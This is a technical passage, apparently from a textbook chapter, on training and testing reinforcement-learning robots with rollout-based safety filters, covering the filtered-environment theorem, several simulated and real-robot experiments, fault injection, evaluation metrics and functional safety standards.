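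If the learning method scores every action, the robot can execute the safe action with the best score instead of the one closest to the policy's original action. For methods that adjust the policy directly, Gros and colleagues derive corrections to the learning rule. Without these corrections, the filter can cause updates that change the policy in the wrong direction.

A filter also reduces the information available to the learner. In the wall example, the robot is 0.39 metres from the wall and moving at 1.2 metres per second after its first acceleration. The filter accepts only braking at about 1.8 metres per second squared or harder, and it replaces every other command with full braking. About 95 per cent of the possible commands therefore produce the same motion and the same reward. The reward doesn't indicate that gentle braking was much closer to acceptable than full acceleration.

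Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect *action aliasing*. They study filters that choose the closest safe action, under which two unsafe actions often still lead to different corrections. A rollout-based filter that switches to its fallback gives all rejected actions in a state the same outcome, so the effect should be stronger. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

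penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)².

The weight w needs to be chosen carefully. Markgraf and colleagues found that the penalty helped a common learning method that chooses actions at random in three of the four tasks they tried. In the fourth, where a point had to find a short path among obstacles, the penalty slightly lowered the return. The best path there runs close to the obstacles, so the penalty conflicts with the task.

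An engineer can treat the filter either as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. The second option requires the derivative of the filter's output with respect to its input. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. With one method that learns a deterministic policy, the environment version often learned better. The policy version caught up after they added extra terms, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. A rollout in a physics engine often can't supply this derivative, so a rollout-based filter usually has to be part of the environment.

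This choice also determines which action the program should record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed action, because the score would otherwise credit an outcome to an action the robot never carried out. But if the filter is part of the environment, recording the proposed action is correct, and the score then describes what happens if the policy proposes that action. If the program records only executed actions, rejected actions can lack a reliable score, and the policy may keep proposing them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that methods that learn only from the current policy's choices must record the proposed action.

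### The filtered-environment theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not lower the best achievable return at all, provided it is perfect. Let Ω* be the maximal safe set, and let A_safe(s) contain the actions that are certain to keep the robot in Ω* from state s. A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into φ(s, a) and meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s).
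- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The filter therefore rejects only actions that could take the robot out of the maximal safe set. The *filtered environment* is the original environment with this filter built in. When the policy proposes a, the robot executes φ(s, a) and earns the reward for that action.

Let V_filtered(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve in the filtered environment from state s. Let V_safe(s) be the highest expected return in the original environment among policies that use only safe actions. Both count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The theorem is

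V_filtered(s) = V_safe(s) for every s in Ω*.

It also covers near-optimal policies. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. In the filtered environment it is

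V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. By the first condition, the filter never outputs an unsafe action. By the second, the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) therefore ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the equation becomes

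V(s) = max over b in A_safe(s) of { r(s, b) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

This is the Bellman equation for a policy that may choose only safe actions. It has only one bounded solution. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest difference between them. Putting both into the right-hand side shows that they differ by at most γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be zero. The two problems therefore have the same values.

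The theorem resolves the objection about the dead end. When the policy trains with the filter on, proposing to drive straight leads to the dead end, so the policy can learn to propose driving 15 degrees to the left instead, which the filter passes unchanged.

The theorem assumes that every training run starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It compares the best possible policies and does not cover how fast they are learned. Oh and colleagues show that if a learning method has a convergence proof, the proof still applies in the filtered environment as long as its other conditions hold, such as trying actions often enough. For large neural networks, such proofs generally don't exist, with or without a filter.

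### What carries over to a rollout-based filter

A rollout-based filter usually fails the second condition, because it rejects safe actions after which its particular fallback can't stop the robot in time. For example, a robot might start at rest 1 metre from a wall and have to stop at the wall as quickly as possible. It can accelerate and brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. With a perfect filter, it can accelerate for half a metre, brake for the other half and arrive after 2 seconds. If the fallback brakes at only half strength, the filter makes the robot start braking after a third of a metre, and the trip takes at least 2.45 seconds however well the policy is trained.

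A weaker result still holds. The best policy in the filtered environment is the best among all policies that use only actions the filter can output, which here are the accepted actions and the fallback's own action. This is because the substitution in the proof works for any such set of actions. The return lost to this restriction depends on how permissive the filter is, so a better fallback can raise the best return that training can achieve.

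This result requires the filter's decision to depend only on the current state. A filter with hysteresis, or one like gatekeeper that stores an accepted plan, may accept an action at one time and reject it at another, even in the same state. The policy then needs the filter's mode or stored plan as an input. Otherwise, the effect of the same action in the same state appears to vary at random.

The safety argument doesn't require a perfect filter. Under its usual assumptions, the induction proof for rollouts also covers an untrained network that outputs random commands, and the training program only has to discard unrecoverable starting states.

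### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on the simulated car in the Goal and Circle tasks, using the margins and two-stage fallback described earlier. In Goal, the car earns reward for getting closer to the target and a bonus for reaching it. In Circle, it earns more for driving faster around the circle and staying closer to the line. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

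They compared four methods:

- *Rollout-based filter.* Its fallback had up to 100 steps.
- *Value-based filter.* It used a learned safety score from the same kind of training as the fallback. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations.
- *Soft actor-critic (SAC).* This standard learning method also trained the policies under both filters. Without a filter, a run simply ended after a violation, so the policy lost all later reward.
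- *Constrained policy optimization (CPO).* This method tries to keep the average number of violations, or their cost, within a budget.

The paper presents the results as curves, which the table puts into words.

| Result | Rollout-based filter | Value-based filter | SAC | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: violations | None | Fewer than SAC | Second most | Most |
| Goal: return | High | Almost the same | Similar | Much lower |
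| Circle: violations | None | Fewer than CPO | Most | Second most |
| Circle: return | Highest | Lower | Lower | Almost none |

With much longer training, CPO caught up in Goal. In Circle, it about matched SAC and the value-based filter but stayed below the rollout-based filter. Policies also learned much faster in Circle with the rollout-based filter. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because an unfiltered car driving fast near the circle often hits the wall, which ends the run. In Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter has less to prevent.

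The filter must have raised the return in Circle by helping SAC find a better policy. An unfiltered policy can choose every action that a filtered one can, so its best possible return is at least as high. Without the filter, SAC must have settled on a policy that was not the best available to it. The theorem doesn't predict this useful effect.

#### What the zero leaves out

Over all seeds and both tasks, the rollout-based filter went 1.25 million steps without a violation, as the induction proof implies for an exact simulation. Safety Gymnasium doesn't give users the car's equations of motion, so the rollouts presumably ran in the benchmark's own simulator, which predicts its own next state without error. The result is good evidence that the program was correct, but it doesn't show how well the filter would work on a real car whose wheels slip.

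The comparison also leaves out the computation used by the rollouts. Each training step could require one simulated step for the proposed action and up to 100 for the fallback. That is up to 10 million extra steps in Goal and 15 million in Circle, though many rollouts probably ended early. On a real robot, it would be reasonable to ignore these steps, because avoiding crashes matters more than saving computation, but the simulation would no longer be exact. In a simulator, crashes do no damage, and the 10 million extra steps in Goal could have been used to train SAC for a hundred times as long.

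The fallback's neural network needed 2 million training steps of its own, 20 times the budget for Goal. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, so they exclude any failures during those 2 million steps. A network that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error will normally hit some first, so an engineer who wants no crashes on a real robot has to train the fallback in simulation.

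Reusing one fallback for several task policies would spread this overhead across them. These two tasks couldn't share a fallback because each network accepts only one input size, and the policies receive 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle.

### Adding the filter only at deployment

The experiment doesn't include a policy trained without the filter and then run with it, so it can't show whether filtered training is better than adding the filter after training. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on a version of the Circle task with the same kind of car. Its filter is a neural network that uses a learned safety score to correct dangerous actions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to an ideal version of the filter, and they state that the theorem guarantees nothing about the learned version.

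| Training on the Circle task | Average return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and filter trained together | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy trained with the finished filter | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy trained without the filter, which was added afterwards | 9.0 | 98.4% |

Leaving the filter out of the policy's training halved the return. The results varied widely between the three seeds. The filter in the last row had also learned from different data, so part of the loss may come from a worse filter. The middle row supports building a filter once and training new policies with it. On a simulated humanoid walking near areas reserved for people, the policy trained with the filter kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return, while the share of safe runs rose from 80.4 to 99.95 per cent.

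#### Robots that compete

A filter's interruptions are especially harmful when an opponent can exploit them. *Turning Safety into Competence* tests this in games between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's line first. In the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

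The paper extends the theorem to such games. If both robots have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its own strategy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to any other safe strategy. This is because any better safe strategy would also be available in the filtered game, where the filter would leave it unchanged. The result covers only opponents that play safely, so a reckless one might still find a weakness.

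The table compares the method with a policy whose training runs ended at every violation. Each row summarises 31,200 simulated matches per game against the other methods.

| Use of the filter | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: safe | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 69.7% | 56.0% | 84.2% |
| Only after training | 46.0% | 69.1% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| During and after training | 77.5% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

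In the asymmetric game, adding the filter after training lowered the robot's win rate by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. The policy kept proposing actions that the filter rejected, and the opponent could exploit this. Robots trained with three other methods did become safer when the filter was added later, but they all won far less often than the robot that had trained with it.

The filter here uses a learned score, and with it the robot still broke a safety rule in 10 to 12 per cent of matches. The matches therefore support filtered training as a way to improve performance, but they don't show that it is free of failures. Against a human on a real field, the robot reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held the human off in 7 of 10 defences. It was safe in 8 of the attacks and 9 of the defences. The best unfiltered robot succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences, but with so few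 trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Learning on the real robot from a cautious policy

No exact simulator exists for a real robot, so some of the learning may have to happen on the robot itself. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts from a cautious policy that already works, such as one trained in an approximate simulator or on recorded data. SOOPER uses this policy as the fallback while a new policy learns to do better.

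Before each action, the program adds the cost of past violations in the run to a prediction of future cost. The prediction assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy, just as a rollout would. The new policy keeps control only if

past cost + predicted future cost < budget.

A neural network makes the prediction and adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the robot is uncertain. The robot is therefore more cautious in unfamiliar situations and becomes less cautious as it collects data.

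The new policy trains in the learned model. Each simulated run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. This encourages the new policy to stay in control only where it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because data from those states may show that more actions can be allowed. In the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues, by contrast, the run continues after an intervention and the policy learns from what follows.

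Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the average shortfall compared with the best policy within the budget approaches zero as training continues. Both results require the cautious policy to be safe on the real robot and the model to estimate its own errors correctly.

A limit on expected cost is weaker than a ban on failures. If hitting a tyre has a cost of 10 and the limit is 1 per run, a robot that hits one tyre every ten runs is within the limit. That failure rate may be acceptable for a model car, but not for a robot carrying boiling water past a child.

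The method was tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller ran at 60 steps per second, with delays in both steering and position measurements. In five repetitions, the car learned to collect about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

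## Testing a filter before relying on it

The safety proof for a rollout-based filter describes an ideal program on a robot that moves exactly as simulated. Tests have to show whether the real program does what the proof describes, and how far the real robot departs from the simulation. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a sign error that takes a minute to find at a desk can wreck a robot in a trial:

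1. Compute g and l for states with known answers, to check signs and units.
2. Replay recorded collisions and check that the filter would have stepped in early enough.
3. Start the stop policy from many states in which l is positive and check that the robot stays safe.
4. Inject faults, such as delays, lost lidar beams and a slippery floor.
5. Run the whole system with several task policies, including a deliberately reckless one.

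Changing the margins, the fallback or the simulator can invalidate earlier test results, so the engineer should repeat the tests from the first step after any such change.

### Margins, recorded collisions and the stop policy

Checking four values catches most sign errors for the simulated car of Oh and colleagues. In the Goal task, every lidar reading is 0 when nothing is in range, and g should then be 2.98 metres. If one reading is 1, g should be −0.02 metres. The value of l should be 0.01 when the car is at rest and −0.99 when it moves at 1 metre per second.

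Units need their own tests. Oh and colleagues give a lidar range of 3 metres for Goal and 6 metres for Circle. A program that used the 6-metre range in Goal would calculate that a pillar 9 centimetres away was 18 centimetres away. If someone set the speed threshold η to 1, meaning 1 centimetre per second, but the program used metres per second, a car moving at 0.9 metres per second would count as stopped.

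A program can also check general rules on thousands of random states. For example, moving the robot straight towards the nearest obstacle must never raise g, and speeding up must never raise l. Another method is to have a second person write the same function independently and compare the two versions. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared their most complex hazard rule with independent versions of its two limiting cases on 20,000 random states and found no disagreement.

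The second test needs logs of real or simulated collisions. In the earlier wall example, the robot starts at 0.50 metres and keeps accelerating. Given a log of that run, the filter should accept the first acceleration and reject the second. A filter that rejects only the third fails the test because the robot can no longer stop in time, even though it has not yet hit the wall. The log doesn't show what would happen after the first rejection, since the filtered robot would have moved differently, so the engineer has to rerun the scene in a simulator with the filter switched on.

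The third test can start with a random sample of states with l > 0, but the worst cases lie at the edges. For a wheeled robot, these are speeds just below η, a g of almost zero, the fastest permitted spin and the steepest permitted floor. The stop policy should run for much longer than the horizon, because slow drift takes time to cause a collision. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) ran this kind of check on a simulated ball that brakes for ten actions. In all 2,500 rollouts they examined, the ball was at rest after braking and touched nothing afterwards.

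### Injecting faults

A fault test should corrupt only what the filter receives, while the simulator keeps the true state for scoring. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, did this by intercepting the distances between a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and its obstacles. They added random noise or passed on distances up to ten simulation steps old. In separate runs, they increased the number of obstacles.

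None of the study's filters simulates a fallback, but the results show why testing a filter under one kind of stress isn't enough. In the crowding test, four of the five filters had no collisions when there were 5 obstacles. A control barrier function did best with 15 obstacles, spending 35 time steps in collision, and a sliding-mode filter did best with 30, spending 96. A filter that repels the robot from obstacles got much worse under noise but had the fewest collisions under delay. Chance may explain part of these results, because the study covers one benchmark case and few random seeds. For example, the sliding-mode filter spent fewer time steps in collision with 30 obstacles than with 15.

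A filter should be tested separately against errors that all point the same way. Cao and colleagues gave their filter wrong distances that stayed constant throughout each run. In one test, the filter's estimate of each of two battery terminals' positions was off by a separate random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, and the hazard rate rose from 1.6 to 9.4 per cent. An error of only 10 millimetres in the size of the carried object raised it to 12.0 per cent, because underestimating the object makes every distance look too large.

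To test for lost lidar rays, the engineer can replace one reading with "nothing detected", then several neighbouring ones, then all of them. With 16 rays and a range of 3 metres, losing one ray widens the gap between its neighbours at full range from 1.17 to 2.30 metres. The robot should slow down or stop when the lidar no longer covers its direction of travel.

The best way to test the filter for a slippery floor is to reduce the robot's braking gradually. In the wall example, the engineer can weaken the real brakes by 1 per cent at a time while the rollout still assumes full strength. At 3 per cent the robot enters the 2-centimetre clearance, and at 8 per cent it touches the wall. Finding the point at which the filter fails is more useful than passing a single test, because the engineer can compare that point with the weakest brakes the robot might have.

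Random faults seldom combine in the worst way. Tsai and colleagues propose a directed search that keeps the simulated scenes closest to harm, changes them slightly and tries again. The search should also favour scenes in which the robot is running out of safe ways to recover. It finds failures faster than random sampling, but the share of its scenes that end in failure does not show how often failures would occur in use.

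### Trials with several task policies

A careful task policy rarely triggers the filter, so a run without accidents may show only that the policy is careful. The engineer should first run each policy without the filter, in simulation or with padded obstacles, and measure how close the robot comes to danger.

In Cao and colleagues' first workcell, the unfiltered robot never brought its load within 35 millimetres of both battery terminals, so even a filter that did nothing would have scored perfectly. The hazard appeared only when they raised the terminals into the robot's path. With a second policy, the load stayed more than 250 millimetres away when the battery stood beside the route, but came within 20 millimetres in 9.4 per cent of runs when the battery stood on the route.

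It is useful to test the filter with the policy intended for use, an early version from its training, a policy that outputs random commands, and one that drives at full speed towards the nearest obstacle. The last is a fair test because the induction proof holds for any task policy. If the robot hits something while running it, at least one assumption of the proof is false or the program has a bug, even if the intended policy would never drive that way.

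For tests on a real robot, Tsai and colleagues suggest harmless substitutes, such as water for a hot drink and a padded moving obstacle for a person. They also insist that if somebody has to catch the robot or press the emergency stop, the run should be logged as a rescue, not as a filter success.

### What each measure hides

No single number describes how well a filter works.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
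|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of runs with at least one failure | How serious the failures were, and whether the robot ever came near danger |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which the filter replaces the action | Whether the interventions were necessary |
| False passes | Share of dangerous actions that the filter accepts | Blindness to one kind of hazard |
| False alarms | Share of safe actions that the filter rejects | Which rejections prevent the robot from finishing |
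| Task success | Share of runs that complete the task | Damage done on the way |
| Time per check | Time from proposed action to decision | The slowest checks, if only the average appears |

The violation rate depends on the definition of a failure. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) counts a collision when an obstacle has moved by more than 1 millimetre, then replays the recorded actions and counts again with a threshold of 10 millimetres. Cao and colleagues rescored one set of runs with a wider definition of the hazard, which reversed the ranking of two filters.

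*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) averages the intervention rate over runs, as is common. A filter that rejects every action has an intervention rate of 100 per cent, but its violation rate and share of false passes are both zero. If the robot starts at rest among fixed obstacles, this filter keeps it safe but prevents it from doing its task. Readers can't tell such a filter from a good one using safety figures alone, so a report also has to include false alarms and task success.

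Measuring false passes and false alarms requires a reference answer for each action. To get one, the engineer can save the state, then simulate the action and the fallback with the most accurate model available. This reference counts an action as dangerous whenever the filter's own fallback fails after it. A filter whose fallback brakes at half strength would therefore show few false alarms, even though it blocks many harmless actions. A second reference that uses full braking or a good planner shows how many harmless actions the filter blocks because its fallback is weak.

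Even a low false-alarm rate per step can make a false alarm likely over a long run. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps as 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is the rate per step. At p = 0.1 per cent and 1,000 steps, this is 63 per cent. A false alarm hardly matters if the robot brakes for a tenth of a second, but it does if every intervention makes a humanoid sink to the floor.

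*SPECOLA* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking robots against written requirements, repeats an older criticism that success rates show little about how a robot fails. It helps to count the runs that are both safe and successful. With Bolla's look-ahead filter, the policy π0.5 completed slightly fewer of the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, but the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points.

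Bolla also ran each scene with and without the filter, using the same starting layout and random numbers both times. Across 200 runs on LIBERO-10, the filter made 50 unsafe runs safe and 3 safe runs unsafe. Comparing only averages would hide those 3 runs, which an engineer should replay first.

Average computing times can mislead because the slowest checks may happen in dangerous situations. Bolla's filter took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average when the proposed action passed, but up to 12.4 seconds when it didn't. The filter changed the action in fewer than one decision in 20, so the median time would reflect only the fast checks.

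#### Zero failures in 1,000 trials

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a robot completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A robot that fails at that rate and works 50 runs a day would have an accident about once a week, yet it would pass the test one time in 20. For n runs without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.47 per cent.

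Independent trials are hard to obtain. A thousand runs in ten rooms are closer to ten trials if the likely cause of failure is a glass door that the lidar can't detect. Oh and colleagues recorded 1.25 million steps without a violation, but those steps were not independent, because successive steps resemble each other and the walls and pillars stayed in the same places throughout. The count of trials also restarts after every repair, because the earlier runs tested a different filter.

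### The battery-recycling study

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tested how the choice of hazard rule, margin and fallback affects a filter. In their simulation, a robot arm carries an object past a charged battery. An object that conducts electricity can short the battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but being close to only one is harmless. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, as the task policy without retraining it. They usually tested each version of the filter from the same 192 starting situations.

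Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from the object to the two terminals, and ρ the filter's margin. The three rules were:

- *Both terminals.* The filter rejects an action if both distances would fall to ρ or below, so g = max(d₁, d₂) − ρ.
- *Either terminal.* It rejects an action if one of them would, so g = min(d₁, d₂) − ρ.
- *Combined.* It applies the first rule with a large margin and the second with a small one.

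At a margin of 5 millimetres, the either-terminal rule had hazards in 8.0 per cent of runs, compared with 31.2 per cent for the both-terminals rule, but this difference was mainly due to the margin. With margins of 10 millimetres for the either-terminal rule and 20 for the both-terminals rule, each had hazards in 1.6 per cent of runs, and the success rates were 44.3 and 42.7 per cent respectively. Testing two filters at the same setting can therefore favour the one that the setting suits better.

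The fallback made a much larger difference. The table shows results for the both-terminals rule, under which a run counts as hazardous if the object ever comes within 20 millimetres of both terminals.

| Fallback | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold position | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
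| Small correction found by optimisation | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable action from a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding the object still reduced successes by two thirds without making the robot safer than retreating did. It also raised the intervention rate tenfold with the same rule and margin, presumably because the policy kept repeating the rejected command. The two fallbacks that changed the policy's action as little as possible left the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where the policy soon pushed it back in. The differences in success between retreating and these two fallbacks could have been due to chance.

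Retreating also worked best with a second policy. It reduced hazards from 9.4 to 3.1 per cent under the both-terminals rule, but only to 6.2 per cent under the either-terminal rule, whose margin did not suit the new object. A monitor that reacted only to contact did not reduce hazards, because two thirds of them occurred without the object touching anything.

These filters predict only three control steps ahead and don't require the robot to reach a terminal safe set, so they lack the guarantee of a full rollout. The study was also done entirely in simulation, with exact distances and no model of electricity. Even the best hazard rate, 3 runs in 192, is compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent. Still, the choice of fallback had such a large effect that engineers should probably compare several before they spend weeks refining g.

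### The study of unnecessary refusals

In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a filter rejects when it works from a world model's latent states, which are compressed images. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. Only the camera images show the block. To label an action, the simulator runs a rollout in which it carries out the action and then brakes. The action is labeled a hazard if the ball touches anything.

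They first group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 40 of 100 safe examples lie in these mixed cells. A filter that gives one answer per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must reject every mixed cell, including the 40 safe examples. The overlap is therefore the lowest false-alarm rate such a filter can achieve on these examples.

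Mootz and colleagues tested filters that were finer than this, because a trained classifier can distinguish examples within a cell. They set each filter's threshold so that it should accept about 2 per cent of hazards, which makes the false alarms comparable. The filters differed in whether the classifier received the planner's own latent state, one also trained on the safety labels, or one from a separate network trained only on those labels.

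| Measure | Planner's latent state | Trained on safety labels as well | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Runs in which the filter stopped the planner | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 39% | 32% | 72% |

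Without a filter, the planner also reached the goal in 72 per cent of runs, but it hit a wall in 37 per cent of all runs and the block in 11 per cent. With the separate safety network, it hit a wall in 6 per cent of runs and the block in 1 per cent.

The third row shows how an average can hide failures on one type of hazard. The filter on the planner's latent state met the 2 per cent target overall but missed more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the reason with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. This filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, while the filter with the separate network was correct on both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs. An engineer can test a rollout-based filter in the same way by moving one chair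 and checking whether the decision changes.

Even the best of these filters often rejected harmless actions. About 168 of every 1,000 recorded actions were hazards, but the filter with the separate network would reject roughly 300, about 135 of them harmless.

The results come from one maze and one world model, and they depend partly on how well each classifier learned. The same kind of classifier rejected 25.9 per cent of safe actions even when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block. The 2 per cent limit applies to random actions like those in the data, but a planner's actions may be harder to judge.

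### What functional safety standards ask

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and other standards adapt it to cars and factory machines. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) examines how safety filters fit these standards.

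The main requirement is to show that risk is acceptably low. Hess and colleagues write the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

- how often the controller behaves hazardously
- the probability that this leads to a critical event
- the probability that the robot can't then avoid harm
- the probability that the harm is severe.

A safety filter mainly reduces the third factor, the probability that the robot fails to avoid a collision in a critical case. Suppose a task policy steers the robot toward a person twice an hour, one in ten of these cases becomes critical, and one in twenty of the resulting collisions causes a severe injury. If the robot fails to avoid a collision in half of the critical cases, the rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 per hour, or one severe injury in 200 hours. A filter that fails in only one of 1,000 critical cases lowers this to one in 100,000 hours.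 Showing that failure rate by testing alone would take about 3,000 independent critical cases without a failure. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates of hundreds of millions of test miles, so they see promise in proofs that cover whole classes of situations.

#### Independence from the task policy

International guidance on artificial intelligence in safety functions recommends a monitor that can switch from the learned controller to a separate backup. Hess and colleagues point out that the standards favour backups without machine learning. A rollout-based filter with a neural network as its fallback fits that preference less well, so the engineer would have to argue that the monitor checks every path the network produces and that the final stop policy is simple enough to verify. The simulator and the stop policy would then have to meet the strictest requirements.

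Independence also applies to sensors and software. Tsai and colleagues warn that a planner, a monitor and a controller can all work as designed and still rely on the same outdated information about the room. If the task policy and the filter use the same neural network to detect people, neither will detect a person the network misses. The task software must also be unable to bypass the filter when sending commands to the motors.

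#### Stated conditions and evidence

The standards require an *operational design domain*, a precise description of the conditions in which the machine may work. For a delivery robot, it might specify level, dry floors, loads up to 5 kilograms and no moving obstacles faster than 1.6 metres per second. The robot also has to detect when it is about to leave these conditions and put itself in a state of minimal risk. Hess and colleagues stress that the filter enforces the limits people give it but doesn't find hazards they missed. If nobody has listed hot liquids as a hazard, the filter may allow a stop that spills coffee over someone.

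Each assumption in the safety proof needs evidence. If the rollout assumes a deceleration of at least 1.6 metres per second squared, the evidence could be braking tests with the heaviest load on the smoothest permitted floor, plus a short brake test before each shift. If the proof assumes that every check finishes within 0.1 seconds, the evidence could be the longest time measured in crowded scenes, plus a timer that triggers the stored fallback. Hess and colleagues assume in their analysis that the robot knows its state and all harmful states exactly. The third factor can be zero under such assumptions, but with real sensors an engineer can only reduce it.

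Filters are expected to reduce the cost of certification, but nobody has yet measured by how much. Proving that a safe set is invariant may take as much work as validating the original controller.

### From symptom to cause

The table lists faults that show up in tests or daily use, and the logged quantity that helps identify each one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quantity to inspect |
|---|---|---|
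| The filter rejects every action in an empty room | Reversed g, or "nothing detected" read as a distance | g with the robot at rest |
| The filter accepts everything, and rollouts end after one step | Reversed l, or wrong units for speed | l at normal driving speed |
| The robot touches an object while g is positive | Lidar measures to the object's centre, or the range is wrong | g at contact, compared with a tape measure |
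| The filter rejects actions in open space, always near the same speed | Horizon too short | l at the last step of the rejected rollouts |
| The robot stops, then rolls into something | Drift or a sloping floor | Speed and g when l turns positive, and the lowest g afterwards |
| A collision follows an accepted action | Model error, delay, or execution of an unchecked action | Predicted and actual positions; checked and executed actions |
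| The motors switch rapidly between two commands | Chattering | Time between switches, and the lowest g in each rollout |
| The robot stays still although a route is open | Deadlock, or a fallback that only holds position | Progress towards the goal, and consecutive rejections |
| The robot misses only one kind of obstacle | The sensor or latent state doesn't show it | False passes for each kind of obstacle |
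| Failures occur mainly in crowded scenes | Late checks, or no workable fallback | Longest time per check, and the share of failed fallback rollouts |
| No failures occur, with or without the filter | The test never reaches the hazard | Smallest g without the filter |
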